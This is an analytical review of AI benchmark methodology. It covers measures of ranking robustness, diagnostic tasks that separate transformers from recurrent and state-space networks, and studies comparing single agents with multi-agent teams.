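The single agent's tiny lead over the centralised team in Kim and colleagues' results is a useful case for these tests. They can be run on the four main domains, then again with software engineering and terminal work added.

| Test | Threshold | Four domains | Six domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size | above 0.2 | 0.01 (fail) | 0.09 (fail) |
| Win rate | above 0.6 | 0.50 (fail) | 0.67 (pass) |
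| Breakdown point | above 0.2 | 0.25 (pass) | 0.17 (fail) |

Both versions rightly mark the lead as fragile, and removing the planning domain reverses it in both. But with four domains, the breakdown point can't be lower than 0.25, so no pair could fail that test. The thresholds make more sense for benchmarks with dozens of tasks.

A trivial lead can also pass these tests. In Rasheed and colleagues' evaluation, the agent framework Pydantic-AI led Agent-zero by an average of half a point over three benchmarks. Its effect size is 0.82, which is conventionally considered "large", its win rate is 100%, and it keeps its lead if any one or two of the benchmarks are removed. Yet half a point would hardly matter to anyone choosing a framework. Like HARMONY, the effect size is relative to the spread, so it needs to be reported with the raw gap.

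A simpler way to check stability is to remove one benchmark at a time. *BenchScope* (2026) did this to a leaderboard that averages six benchmarks. Removing MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, moved the leading model from first to fourth place, even though the overall ranking barely changed (Kendall's tau was 0.946).

Ranking models by win rate reduces the influence of a few tasks on which model comes first. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) calculated how many of MMLU's 57 subjects a developer would have to train a model on for it to rank first, assuming the training produced a perfect score in each. The median was 16 subjects when the ranking used the mean score and 44.5 when it used the mean win rate. Win rate is more resistant because it ignores margins, so a 28-point lead in finance counts no more than a one-point lead.

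### Ranges, worst domains and full profiles

Unlike HARMONY, the range, a system's best domain score minus its worst, measures how large the differences between domains are. But those differences can come entirely from some domains being harder than others. In *IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), a test of industrial knowledge, scores averaged 0.16 lower in metallurgy than in power, and all 18 models had the same best and worst domains.

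The worst domain score is useful when every kind of work has to meet a minimum standard. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) used it to help choose a model for summarising meetings. Of the six candidates, Mistral-7B had the highest worst score across five collections of meetings, at 0.824.

The lowest domain score is noisy, and it tends to fall as the number of domains grows. If a system's true success rate is 50% in every domain and each domain has 100 items, its lowest observed score will average about 45% with four domains and about 42% with ten.

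Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, tested whether rewritten prompts improved a model's accuracy on its worst group of examples. The best prompt's apparent gain from chance alone was about three times as large on the worst-group score as on the whole test. The worst-group score can also understate real progress. One prompt raised accuracy at detecting toxic comments in Amharic, the worst language, by 6.1 points, but the worst-group score rose by only 2.4 points because German then had the lowest accuracy.

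A compromise between the mean and the minimum is the generalised mean, which Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied to scores in ten cognitive domains:

M_p = ((1/n) Σ s_i^p)^(1/p)

With p = 1, M_p is the plain mean. As p falls, weak domains count for more, and in the limit only the weakest matters. Fourati averages M_p over p from −1 to 1, which lowers GPT-5's score from 58% to 24%. Much of the drop comes from a single zero, for long-term memory storage. The formula breaks down when a score is zero, so Fourati replaces the zero with one part in a million. Using 1% instead would raise the geometric mean (the case p = 0) from 16% to about 40%.

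None of these single-system measures would reveal that the single agent and the centralised team have opposite strengths:

| Measure over four domains | One agent | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.466 | 0.463 |
| HARMONY | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Range | 0.311 | 0.349 |
| Worst domain | 0.318 | 0.282 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0.427 | 0.405 |

With equal weights, none of the five measures depends on which score belongs to which domain. Swapping the team's finance and planning scores would leave its column unchanged, even though its profile would then be much like the single agent's. Naming the worst domain (web research for the single agent, planning for the team) helps a little.

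The full profile keeps every domain's score, and with four domains it takes fewer numbers than the table above. With 57 subjects, it is hard to read, and many of the apparent peaks and dips will be due to chance. A good short summary for choosing between two systems gives both means and each system's largest lead over the other, with the domains named.

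## Choosing tasks that separate one architecture from another

Every measure in the previous section uses scores on tasks already chosen. If none of those tasks depends on the feature that distinguishes two architectures, even a full profile of domain scores will show no difference between them. To reveal a difference, a benchmark designer can start with that feature and build tasks that depend on it.

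### How to design a diagnostic task

The designer first looks for something that one architecture can do only with much more memory, computation or training than the other needs. The designer then writes a task that requires it, in several versions that differ only in how much of it they require. If the first architecture's score falls as the requirement increases while the other's stays level, that requirement is probably responsible. A gap on a single task is much weaker evidence, because any difference between the two systems could have caused it.

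A system that is worse at everything would also lose on a task chosen to expose its architecture's weakness. The benchmark therefore also needs tasks on which that architecture should beat its rival, and neutral tasks on which neither should have an advantage. If one system leads on the neutral tasks as well, something else is affecting the scores, such as better training or familiarity with the question format.

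The designer should write down all these predictions before running anything. With enough tasks, some will separate any two systems by luck, and it is easy to think up a reason afterwards.

This approach also works for scaffolds and teams of agents, but it is clearest for neural networks, where some of the predictions follow from arithmetic. A designer comparing attention with recurrent networks, the family with fixed-size memories that includes state-space networks, might predict the following:

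| Task | What to vary | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Copy a random text | Length | Attention keeps working, fixed-size memory fails |
| Look up an entry, with the question after the text | Length | Attention keeps working, fixed-size memory fails |
| Keep track of one value that changes | Length | Fixed-size memory does at least as well |
| Look up an entry in a few short sentences | Wording | No difference |

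### Why copying must eventually fail

Suppose a model reads 1,000 random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,768 and then has to repeat them. Since 32,768 is 2^15, each token carries 15 bits of information and the whole text carries 15,000. A memory of m bits has at most 2^m possible states. When a recurrent model starts writing its copy, that state is all it has left of the text, so each state can produce only one copy. For a vocabulary of D tokens and a text of L tokens, this gives

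share of texts copied perfectly ≤ 2^m / D^L

In *Repeat After Me* (2024), Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues proved this limit for every model with a fixed-size memory. If the memory is only ten bits too small for the text, the model can copy at most about one text in a thousand without a mistake. A bigger memory lets the model copy longer texts, but a long enough text will exceed any fixed memory.

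A transformer can avoid the problem by looking back at earlier tokens. Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that finds where its last n tokens appeared earlier and writes the token that followed them. This fails only if the same n tokens occur twice in the text, which has a probability below L²/D^n if the text is random. For the 1,000-token text, matching just two tokens at a time would fail in fewer than one case in a thousand.

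The proof shows that a limit exists, but in practice it may apply only to very long inputs. Jelassi and colleagues point out that a memory of 1,000 ordinary 32-bit numbers can hold about 2,000 tokens, and real models have much larger memories. Experiments are needed to show whether a network learns to use that capacity.

### Early copying and recall experiments

Jelassi and colleagues trained small transformers and Mamba models, which are state-space networks, to copy strings of up to 300 random letters. Such a string carries only about 1,400 bits, but Mamba needed about 100 times as many training examples as the transformers to learn the task. In another test, the models trained on strings of up to 50 tokens and had to copy longer ones. Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 tokens. The transformers declined more gradually, and one with a position encoding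 designed for copying was still almost perfect at 1,000 tokens.

A pair of lookup tasks separates transformers from Mamba well. The model gets a text and a short key taken from it, and must write what followed the key in the text. If the key comes after the text, the model must have stored the whole text, and the transformers did far better than Mamba on texts longer than those in training. If the key comes first, the model only has to watch for it, and Mamba handled the longer texts perfectly, matching the best transformer and beating the others. Both tasks contain the same material in a different order, so a difference in general ability can't explain why Mamba fell behind on one task but not the other.

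Jelassi and colleagues cite earlier work on tracking a single stored value, a task that should favour recurrent networks outright. In that work, transformers failed to generalise to new kinds of input, while an older type of recurrent network generalised easily.

A diagnostic task can also be too easy to reveal a real weakness. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, studied gated convolutions, networks that mix tokens using filters that don't change with the text. These networks had perfectly solved earlier tests of associative recall, in which a model reads a list of pairs and then gives the partner of one item, but they were worse than attention models at predicting real text. On average, 82% of the gap came from the 6.4% of tokens that completed a relatively rare word pair seen earlier in the same text. On these tokens, an attention model with 70 million parameters (learned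 numbers) beat a gated convolution model with 1.4 billion.

The old test had one question per text, always in the same position, and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. Arora and colleagues replaced it with multi-query associative recall (MQAR), which has many questions at varying positions and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. For example, after reading "A 4 B 3 C 6", a model has to answer 6 for C and 4 for A. Attention solved MQAR at every length from 64 to 512 tokens with only 64 numbers to represent each token. To get above 90% accuracy, the convolution networks needed at least as many numbers per token as there were tokens in the text.

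Arora and colleagues then tested their explanation by adding attention to three layers of a convolution network, but only at tokens that had already occurred in the text. This closed about 85% of the gap on the recall tokens. Adding attention at random positions closed about a third of the gap in a smaller model and none of it in a larger one. Comparing the two placements gives better evidence about the cause than any comparison of finished models, because little changed apart from where attention was added.

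Researchers still use MQAR to compare recurrent designs. *Memory by Design* (2026) tests models on settings that range from 4 key-value pairs in 64 tokens to 256 pairs in 1,024 tokens. In the first three settings, only the number of pairs increases while the length stays at 64 tokens, which isolates the effect of adding pairs. In the later settings, the number of pairs and the length increase together, so a drop in accuracy could come from either. *Rodimus* (2024) leaves full-attention models out of its MQAR comparison because they get perfect scores, so the task also can't rank transformers against one another.

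### A better average with a worse memory

Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) ran the comparison on a larger scale in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*. They trained a transformer, a Mamba-2 model and a hybrid, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. Four of the hybrid's 56 layers used attention. The table shows each model's average over 13 scores from 12 standard tasks, and some of the individual scores.

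| Task | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 43.8 | 48.1 | 47.7 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 69.2 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
| MMLU, no worked examples | 45.7 | 47.3 | 51.5 |
| MMLU, five worked examples | 50.1 | 48.7 | 53.6 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 39.5 | 37.7 | 39.7 |
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 53.4 | 51.9 | 58.7 |
| Average of all 13 scores | 53.2 | 54.7 | 55.8 |

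Mamba-2 beats the transformer on average and on ten of the 13 scores, and never trails by more than two points. These scores don't show that Mamba-2 has trouble looking up a phone number. Given a list of names and numbers, the transformer was nearly 100% accurate up to its full training length of 4,096 tokens, while Mamba-2 began making mistakes at around 500 tokens. Its wrong answers usually had several digits right, so it had kept an approximate version of the list. A version of the hybrid with extra training on long texts did the task perfectly on phone books of over 150,000 tokens.

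MMLU shows why controls are necessary, since its scores depend partly on whether a model has learned the test format. The standard format lists four answers and expects a letter. After only 1.1 trillion training tokens, the transformer scored 46% in this format with five worked examples, while Mamba-2 scored 29%, barely better than guessing. When Waleffe and colleagues removed the list and instead measured the probability each model assigned to the full text of each answer, the scores were 39% and 38%. Mamba-2 had learned about as much of the material as the transformer but had not yet learned the format. By 3.5 trillion tokens, the gap in the standard format had shrunk to 1.4 points, but Mamba-2 still had trouble with phone books.

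Waleffe and colleagues also tried giving the name before the phone book, similar to the key-first task from Jelassi and colleagues. Mamba-2 improved but still failed on lists shorter than its training length. The results probably differ because Jelassi and colleagues trained their models on the lookup task itself, while Waleffe and colleagues used models trained on general text, which may not teach a network every strategy it could learn.

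### Allen-Zhu's tasks and the 2025 results

Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, argues that copying and recall are too shallow for comparing architectures, because small networks with few layers can solve them. Allen-Zhu instead trained small models on five synthetic tasks that require several internal steps, without letting the models write out their reasoning. The first comparison included a transformer and three networks with fixed-size memories: Mamba-2, Gated DeltaNet and gated linear attention.

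| Task | What the model has to do | Strongest network |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Follow a chain of links given in the text | Transformer |
| Brevo | List everything that an item depends on | Gated DeltaNet |
| Capo | Memorise facts from invented biographies | Mamba-2 |
| Mano | Solve nested sums using memorised arithmetic | Mamba-2 |
| Lano | Write sequences that obey an invented grammar | Transformer |

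Gated linear attention did worst overall, but this turned out to have little to do with its type of memory. Allen-Zhu added what the paper calls Canon layers, which let each token draw directly on the three tokens before it:

h'_t = h_t + w_0 h_t + w_1 h_{t−1} + w_2 h_{t−2} + w_3 h_{t−3}

Here h_t is the list of numbers representing token t, and the weights w are learned. With these layers, gated linear attention could follow four links instead of one and matched or beat Mamba-2. The original ranking had partly measured which networks could already mix neighbouring tokens well.

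Once every network had Canon layers, the fixed-size memories stored about 40% more knowledge per parameter than the transformers, while the transformers followed chains two to four times as long. A good set of diagnostic tasks should show such differences. All the networks had the same training budget, so these are differences in how fast they learn a skill, and more training might reduce them.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether such differences survive in larger models trained on ordinary text. The study comprises 64 training runs, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters and at least a trillion tokens each. In one task, the model reads five people's birth years, scattered through unrelated text from Wikipedia, and then has to give the first person's year. Guessing among the five years would score 20%. The results for the 8-billion-parameter models were:

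| Unrelated text | Transformers | Fixed-size memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99–100% | 99–100% |
| 500 tokens | 99.5–100% | 95–98% |
| 2,000 tokens | Above 97% | At most 68% |
| 4,000 tokens | Up to 95% | At most 50% |

The first row is a control, since all the models can answer the question when there is no unrelated text. As predicted, the gap between them widens as unrelated text is added. This gap did not appear on standard benchmarks. Across 13 of them, Gated DeltaNet with Canon layers averaged 67.9 and a matching transformer averaged 67.1. But with 2,000 tokens of unrelated text, Gated DeltaNet found the right year 68% of the time, compared with 98% for the transformer.

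Lack of room can't be the reason, because the fixed-size memories in these models contain about 34 million numbers. Even at 16 bits per number, that is enough in principle to store more than 30 million tokens. Allen-Zhu suggests that a recurrent network has to learn to keep the birth years in memory while it reads other text, before it knows what the question will be. A transformer doesn't need to learn this because it keeps every token.

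Two other tasks in the study did not separate the architectures, because one was too easy and the other too hard. Equal scores on such tasks are not evidence that two architectures are equally good. In the easy task, a "needle in a haystack" test, the model has to find an artificial sentence about a "special magic number". Every model scored above 99% at 500 tokens, since the sentence is so unlike its surroundings that even a fixed-size memory can easily keep it. In the hard task, Allen-Zhu gave models three birth years and three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", then asked for Bob's birth year. Almost every model scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, and only the largest transformers reached about 50%.

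These results also help explain why developers build hybrids. Qwen3-Next (2025) alternates attention with Gated DeltaNet layers, and Falcon-H1 (2025) runs attention and Mamba-2 side by side. In *Can Mamba Learn How to Learn?* (2024), hybrids learned faster and reached higher accuracy than a pure transformer on an artificial-language task that favours transformers. But when Allen-Zhu tried several hybrids on the question about Bob, none could answer it reliably. Hybrids are also hard to diagnose, because a good score doesn't show which layers are responsible for it.

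### The benchmark lottery

Designers who can build tasks to expose a particular weakness can presumably also build a benchmark that makes their favourite architecture win. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argued in *The Benchmark Lottery* that this happens even without intent, because the choice of tasks often decides which method looks best. They averaged the scores of about 55 models over every possible set of four of the eight language tasks in SuperGLUE, and the 70 sets produced six different winners. On Long Range Arena, a benchmark for transformers designed to handle long inputs, the overall winner did not come first on any of the five tasks they list.

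In Waleffe and colleagues' results after 1.1 trillion training tokens, Mamba-2 leads the transformer by 68.6 to 67.9 on the average of five tasks. Adding the two MMLU scores to the average puts the transformer ahead by 60.6 to 57.3, and much of that change comes from the multiple-choice format.

The choice of tasks can also steer research. Dehghani and colleagues note that seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, involve comparing two or more pieces of text. Transformers have a built-in advantage at this because attention can link the pieces directly. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that researchers might have put more work into convolutional language models if the benchmark had used other, equally sensible tasks.

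Diagnostic tasks avoid part of this problem because they don't have to produce an overall winner. A model with fixed-size memory loses track of birth years as the text grows, whichever other tasks are in the benchmark. A designer who has to predict where the favoured architecture will lose also has less freedom to rig the result. But averaging the diagnostic tasks would make the winner depend on the choice of tasks again, since attention would win on a benchmark of ten recall tasks and one tracking task. Diagnostic tasks also still influence research, because if MQAR is the standard test for recurrent networks, researchers will favour designs that do well on it.

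### Do synthetic tasks predict real use?

The other main objection is that success on invented tasks may be weak evidence of success on ordinary work. For example, networks that solved the old recall test perfectly still had trouble recalling words in real text. MQAR is more likely to be relevant because Arora and colleagues designed it around errors they had found networks making on real text.

Allen-Zhu lists seven findings from the small synthetic models and checks them against the large runs. Five held up, including the weak retrieval of models with fixed-size memories and the near-tie between gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet once both had Canon layers. The sixth rests on unpublished runs. The seventh, that models with fixed-size memories learn multi-step reasoning more slowly, remains untested because hardly any of the large models learned such reasoning.

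This is a good record, but the same researcher designed the tasks, trained the models and judged the matches. The studies also compare only four families of networks, and a random ranking of four would match the true order one time in 24. Allen-Zhu also argues that the synthetic tasks are the better test, since training on ordinary text often fails to reveal real differences. That is plausible when every model scores near chance. It would be risky as a general rule, because any failed prediction could then be blamed on the real-world test.

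Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, propose directly checking a benchmark's predictive validity, which is the correlation between systems' rankings on the benchmark and their rankings on tasks outside it. They suggest testing it on held-out items, on whole categories left out of the ranking, and on reworded tasks. In a competition for AI agents, the correlation between public and hidden rankings was 0.69 for planning, with 20 teams. For carrying out tasks it was −0.13, but with only 13 teams the plausible range ran from −0.64 to 0.45. These figures are for complete agents, and comparisons of network architectures usually include even fewer systems.

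With so few architectures, we learn more by checking whether the predicted gap appears in realistic tasks and how large it is. Jelassi and colleagues found that Mamba and a transformer did about equally well at answering questions about short paragraphs, but Mamba's scores fell faster as the paragraphs got longer. Allen-Zhu also tested the largest models on a set of reading tasks with passages of up to about 2,000 tokens. The best transformer led the best model with a fixed-size memory by about 3 points, compared with 30 points on the birth-year task with 2,000 tokens of unrelated text. Half of the reading scores come from versions that repeat the passage, which helps recurrent networks, so 3 points may be an underestimate. Even so, the gap in answering questions about short documents should be much closer to 3 points than to 30.

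## How the best organisation of agents changes with the task

A designer can work out in advance that a model with a fixed-size memory will fail to copy a long enough text. Researchers can make few such predictions about teams of agents, so they mostly have to try several ways of organising the agents on the same tasks and compare the scores. Kim and colleagues ran one of the broadest such comparisons.

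### Five organisations on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues tested a single agent and four kinds of team. The teams differ in whether they have a coordinator and whether their members exchange messages directly.

| | No direct messages | Direct messages |
|---|---|---|
| No coordinator | Independent | Decentralised |
| Coordinator | Centralised | Hybrid |

In the independent team, three agents work alone and a final step joins their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. In the centralised team, a coordinator gives work to three agents in up to five rounds. In the decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds. The hybrid team adds a limited number of direct messages to the centralised design.

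All five organisations used the same tools and task instructions. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and ranged from GPT-5 nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The study tested 45 combinations of model and organisation on each of four benchmarks and 40 on each of two others, for a total of 260 configurations. The table shows mean scores across the models, in per cent.

| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
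|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | Centralised, 63.1 (+28.2 points, +80.8%) | Independent, about 55 (+20 points, +57%) |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | Decentralised, 66.4 (+3.5 points, +5.6%) | Independent, about 56 (−7 points, −11%) |
| Web research | 31.8 | Decentralised, 34.7 (+2.9 points, +9.2%) | Independent, about 21 (−11 points, −35%) |
| Planning | 56.8 | Hybrid, 34.6 (−22.2 points, −39.1%) | Independent, 17.0 (−39.8 points, −70.0%) |
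| Software engineering | 52.2 | Hybrid, 51.1 (−1.1 points, −2.1%) | Independent, 44.4 (−7.8 points, −14.9%) |
| Terminal work | 34.4 | Independent, 35.0 (+0.6 points, +1.7%) | Centralised, 27.8 (−6.6 points, −19.2%) |

The largest loss is bigger than the largest gain in points, but smaller as a relative change. The independent team comes last on five of the six benchmarks, but it still gains about 20 points in finance, compared with 28 for the centralised team. Much of the gain in finance seems to come from having three agents do the research, with or without coordination.

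With only 20 tasks per model in software engineering and terminal work, the 95% interval for a single model's score typically extends about 20 points either way. Adding up the results for each model shows how small some of the differences are. The single agent solved 94 of 180 software tasks and the hybrid team 92. In terminal work, the single agent solved 62 and the independent team 63. The centralised team solved 12 fewer terminal tasks than the single agent, but seven of those 12 come from one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. (These totals cover nine models, although Kim and colleagues count eight.)

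### Why splitting the work helps in finance and hurts in crafting

The records of individual runs explain the two extremes fairly well. Agents can research the parts of a financial question in any order, and the coordinator only has to merge their findings. Crafting an item in Minecraft takes a short series of moves, each of which changes what the next one can do, so extra agents have little useful work to do.

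Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a more general reason. If every agent has the same evidence, messages between them can't add any information about the answer. Discussion may still help by making the agents compute for longer, but so might letting one agent think for longer. The proof assumes agents without tools, so it applies to these benchmarks only by analogy. The analogy fits because every member of the crafting team could see the inventory, while the financial researchers each found documents that the others hadn't read.

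The web research results are harder to explain. Gathering facts from several sites looks as easy to divide among agents as the finance work, and the single agent scores about the same on both, yet the best team gains only 2.9 points. Kim and colleagues suggest that agents on the open web can't easily verify what the others report. That may be right, but the explanation came after the results. Their numerical measure of task complexity isn't a reliable explanation either. It is circular, because it depends partly on how badly teams did on each benchmark, and it gives finance (0.407) and planning (0.419) almost the same score.

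### Unequal budgets

Kim and colleagues write that single agents and teams had the same total number of steps and reasoning tokens, but the settings they list don't fit this well. A single agent had to stop after ten steps, while the three workers in a centralised team could take 45 between them, at three steps per worker in each of five rounds. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns per task, compared with 11.4 for independent teams, 26 to 28 for decentralised and centralised teams, and 44.3 for hybrids. Judging by the figures for success per token, the teams also used between 1.3 and 4.8 times as many tokens as a single agent. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, who audited nine multi-agent studies, classifies the budgets in Kim and colleagues' study as only approximately matched.

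Some results hold despite this. Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, a team's gain counts only against a baseline that used at least as many resources. A baseline that did at least as well without using more resources than the team rules the gain out. The planning result holds because the teams lost despite their larger budgets. The finance result is more doubtful. A single agent that covers too little material in ten steps might cover much more in 45, and we can't tell from these runs how much of the 28-point gain would remain.

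In the audited studies, teams beat one answer from a single agent in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of them the gain disappeared once the single agent could sample several answers. In one of the studies, by Choi and colleagues, single answers were right 67.0% of the time and debates between five agents 71.5%. A majority vote over the five agents' answers before the debate was right 74.7% of the time.

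Debate is expensive partly because agents have to read one another's messages. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, and each reads the others' latest answers before writing its next one. The tokens for one debate would then pay for

k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

independent answers, where r is the share of a single call's tokens that the model writes itself. With three agents, three rounds and prompts as long as the answers (r = 0.5), one debate costs as much as 15 independent answers. Voting isn't always a practical alternative, however. It works well on multiple-choice questions, but it is less clear how to vote on a series of changes to a database.

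### The proposed causes and the regression

Kim and colleagues propose four reasons why teams do badly. Messages take effort, large sets of tools make coordination harder, a team has little to add when a single agent is already good, and errors spread unless someone checks the work. To test these ideas, they fitted a regression with 20 parameters to the 260 scores. Its most important terms are

score = 0.430 + 0.126 I + 0.250 P + 0.166 log(1 + T) + 0.040 log(1 + n) − 0.236 P log(1 + n) − 0.096 E T + …

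Here I is the model's score on an index of general ability, P is the single agent's score, T is the number of tools and n is the number of agents. E is efficiency, the success rate divided by the number of turns relative to a single agent. All are in standard deviations from their averages.

The two terms in log(1 + n) combine to log(1 + n) × (0.040 − 0.236 P). This is zero when P is 0.040 / 0.236, or 0.17 standard deviations above average, which Kim and colleagues convert to a score of about 45%. Their practical rule is therefore that adding agents helps if a single agent would solve fewer than 45% of the tasks, and hurts if it would solve more. They call this capability saturation.

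The threshold is imprecise. The 95% interval for the coefficient 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, and this uncertainty alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it. Scores from the same benchmark also tend to be correlated, and after allowing for this, the −0.236 term is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105). Kim and colleagues still describe capability saturation as their most robust finding because the 0.250 term for P remains significant. But that term only shows that scores are higher on tasks where single agents do well, which would be true even without saturation.

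The evidence for the other causes is no stronger:

- The term for efficiency and tools (−0.096) also loses significance, with p = 0.205. There are only six benchmarks, and so only six tool counts, to estimate it from. The office benchmark has the most tools, 16, and a team came first there. In terminal work, Kim and colleagues blame the centralised team's poor result on there being too few tools.
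- A term for message overhead and tools was highly significant when they analysed four benchmarks. With six, it shrank from −0.162 to −0.033.
- Independent teams "amplify" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. This is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, and it doesn't mean 17 times as many failed tasks. On the four main benchmarks, independent teams failed 63% of tasks and single agents 53%.

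A more basic problem is that five organisations are too few for any regression to separate these causes. Kim and colleagues measured overhead, message density, redundancy, efficiency and error amplification once per organisation and used the same values on every benchmark. Together with the number of agents, that makes six properties for only five organisations.

### How a weak predictor can pick the winner

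On held-out configurations, the regression explains 37% of the variance in scores (a cross-validated R² of 0.373), yet it picks the best organisation 87% of the time. Both can be true because large errors in the predicted scores lower R² but don't affect the choice if the best organisation still has the highest predicted score. For example, if the regression predicts 20% for a single agent and 45% for a centralised team, and the actual scores are 35% and 63%, it correctly picks the team even though its predictions are 15 and 18 points too low.

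The 87% doesn't apply to new kinds of task. In January 2026, Kim and colleagues announced that an earlier version of the regression picked the best architecture for 87% of "unseen tasks". But the test held out individual configurations, so the regression had already been fitted to results from other models using the same organisation on the same benchmark. A lookup table that picks whichever organisation won for the other models would be a tougher comparison. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that predicting scores on a benchmark left out entirely is much harder.

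The detailed measurements of coordination also add little. A regression with only four parameters, based on the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, has an R² of 0.360. The full version ranks last of the four that Kim and colleagues compared by the Akaike information criterion, a standard score that penalises extra parameters.

They also tried the full regression on three newer models doing web research: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. For all three, it wrongly predicted that the hybrid team would do best. The hybrid scored 6 to 9 points lower than the best team, and with GPT-5.2 it also scored 6 points lower than the single agent. This test is small, but it is the closest to how a developer would use the regression.

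### Testing the 45% rule

Kim and colleagues report that the 45% rule held in 15 of 16 cases in software engineering and terminal work. In each case, they compared a model's single-agent score with the best of its four team scores. This favours teams, because the best of four noisy scores is likely to be high partly by chance, and a developer has to choose a team beforehand. The rule holds in 13 cases if the average of the four team scores is used instead. All three failures are in terminal work, among the six models that should have benefited from a team under the rule.

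Luck alone can also produce the pattern. If a single agent happens to do badly on its 20 tasks, a team will probably look helpful by comparison, and if it happens to do well, the team will look harmful.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, ran a preregistered test of the rule in customer service, using simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a phone company. In their centralised team, one agent talked to the customer, another used the database and a third advised on company policy. Of 13 valid comparisons with a single agent, the team lost 12 and tied one. In the main analysis, it scored 28 points lower on average. In the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit, the team lost by 13 and 22 points. When its output-token limit was removed, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

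However, the team was seriously handicapped because its coordinator couldn't see the descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only about a quarter of the coordinator's orders to change data exactly as written. Yang and Shi had built a fix but didn't rerun the experiment with it. When a different model played the simulated customer, the team led by 10 points instead of tying. The study is good evidence against applying the 45% rule everywhere, but weaker evidence that no team could help in customer service.

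The same caution applies to the results of Kim and colleagues, who tested one implementation of each organisation. They argue that communication overhead imposes a hard limit beyond three or four agents. But in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), results kept improving up to 128 agents. Those agents have no assigned jobs and publish findings in a shared store, where citations from other agents help identify the useful messages. The paper proposes that earlier designs lost performance because their agents read without any limit.

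The nine main models are also more than a year old. If capability saturation is real, teams should become less useful as models improve, an idea reflected in the title of the study's journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). This hasn't happened yet on web research, where the decentralised team beat the single agent by 3, 14 and 6 points with the three newer models, compared with an average of 2.9 points with the older ones. These results are consistent with the 45% rule, since none of the three newer models scored above 45% alone, but they mean a newer model isn't by itself a reason to avoid teams.

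### Changing one design choice at a time

Moving from one agent to a team changes memory, messages and division of labour at once. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) tries to isolate the effects of such choices with MAFBench, a suite of tests for agent frameworks. Each test changes one feature and keeps the model and tasks fixed.

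In the memory tests, two agents with opposite strengths again score nearly the same overall. Both agents in the table use the LangGraph framework and the same model. One only searches a store of past text, while the other also keeps some recent text in its prompt.

| Memory task | Search only | Search and recent text |
|---|---|---|
| Finding facts | 33.2 | 43.6 |
| Learning during a session | 11.4 | 28.9 |
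| Understanding long texts | 30.4 | 20.4 |
| Replacing outdated facts | 20.2 | 0.1 |
| Plain mean | 23.8 | 23.3 |

Since little else changed, the type of memory is the most likely cause of these differences. But Orogat and colleagues ran each version only once, and some of the gaps reflect fewer tasks than they appear to. For example, both agents scored 40.8 on detailed questions about long texts, so the whole difference in that row comes from a summarising task, where the agent with recent text scored zero.

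In another test, Orogat and colleagues connected up to 100 agents in different networks. When all the agents had to agree on one answer, they succeeded consistently only if every agent was linked to every other. When agents had to form pairs with their neighbours, 50 fully connected agents had a success rate of 24%, compared with 68% in a sparse network with a few well-connected hubs. But the number of rounds depended on how far messages had to travel, so the fully connected agents got three rounds and those in the sparse network got 11. The extra rounds may explain some of the gap.

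Testing only one implementation of a design can give misleading results about its speed. In the speed tests, Concordia, a framework in which agents act through a simulated environment, took about 31 seconds to answer "What is 2+2?", while a direct call to the same model took half a second. Orogat and colleagues wrote a minimal framework with the same basic design as Concordia, and it also took about half a second, so the delay came from Concordia's implementation rather than its design.

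Some design choices matter only for weaker models. The CrewAI framework can make the model write a plan in a fixed format before it answers. This cut Qwen-7B's score on school maths from 13.0% to 3.4%, largely because 85% of its outputs broke the format. A free-form plan raised the score to 28.7%. Claude Opus 5 never broke the format, but neither kind of plan improved its accuracy, and the fixed format made it 9 to 15 times slower.

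### Planning everything first or deciding step by step

An agent can also decide on each action as it goes or plan the whole job in advance. *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on 650 business procedures that use services such as Slack and Salesforce, testing the procedures under 3,220 sets of inputs and conditions. In the second approach, called global planning, the model writes a complete workflow, including any branches and loops, which then runs without further help from the model.

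Step-by-step agents were more accurate with every model. Their lead was 41 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 15 with GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 with Claude Opus 5, the last two using extended reasoning. But the lead grew from one generation to the next in the Gemma, Llama and GLM families, so it hasn't shrunk steadily.

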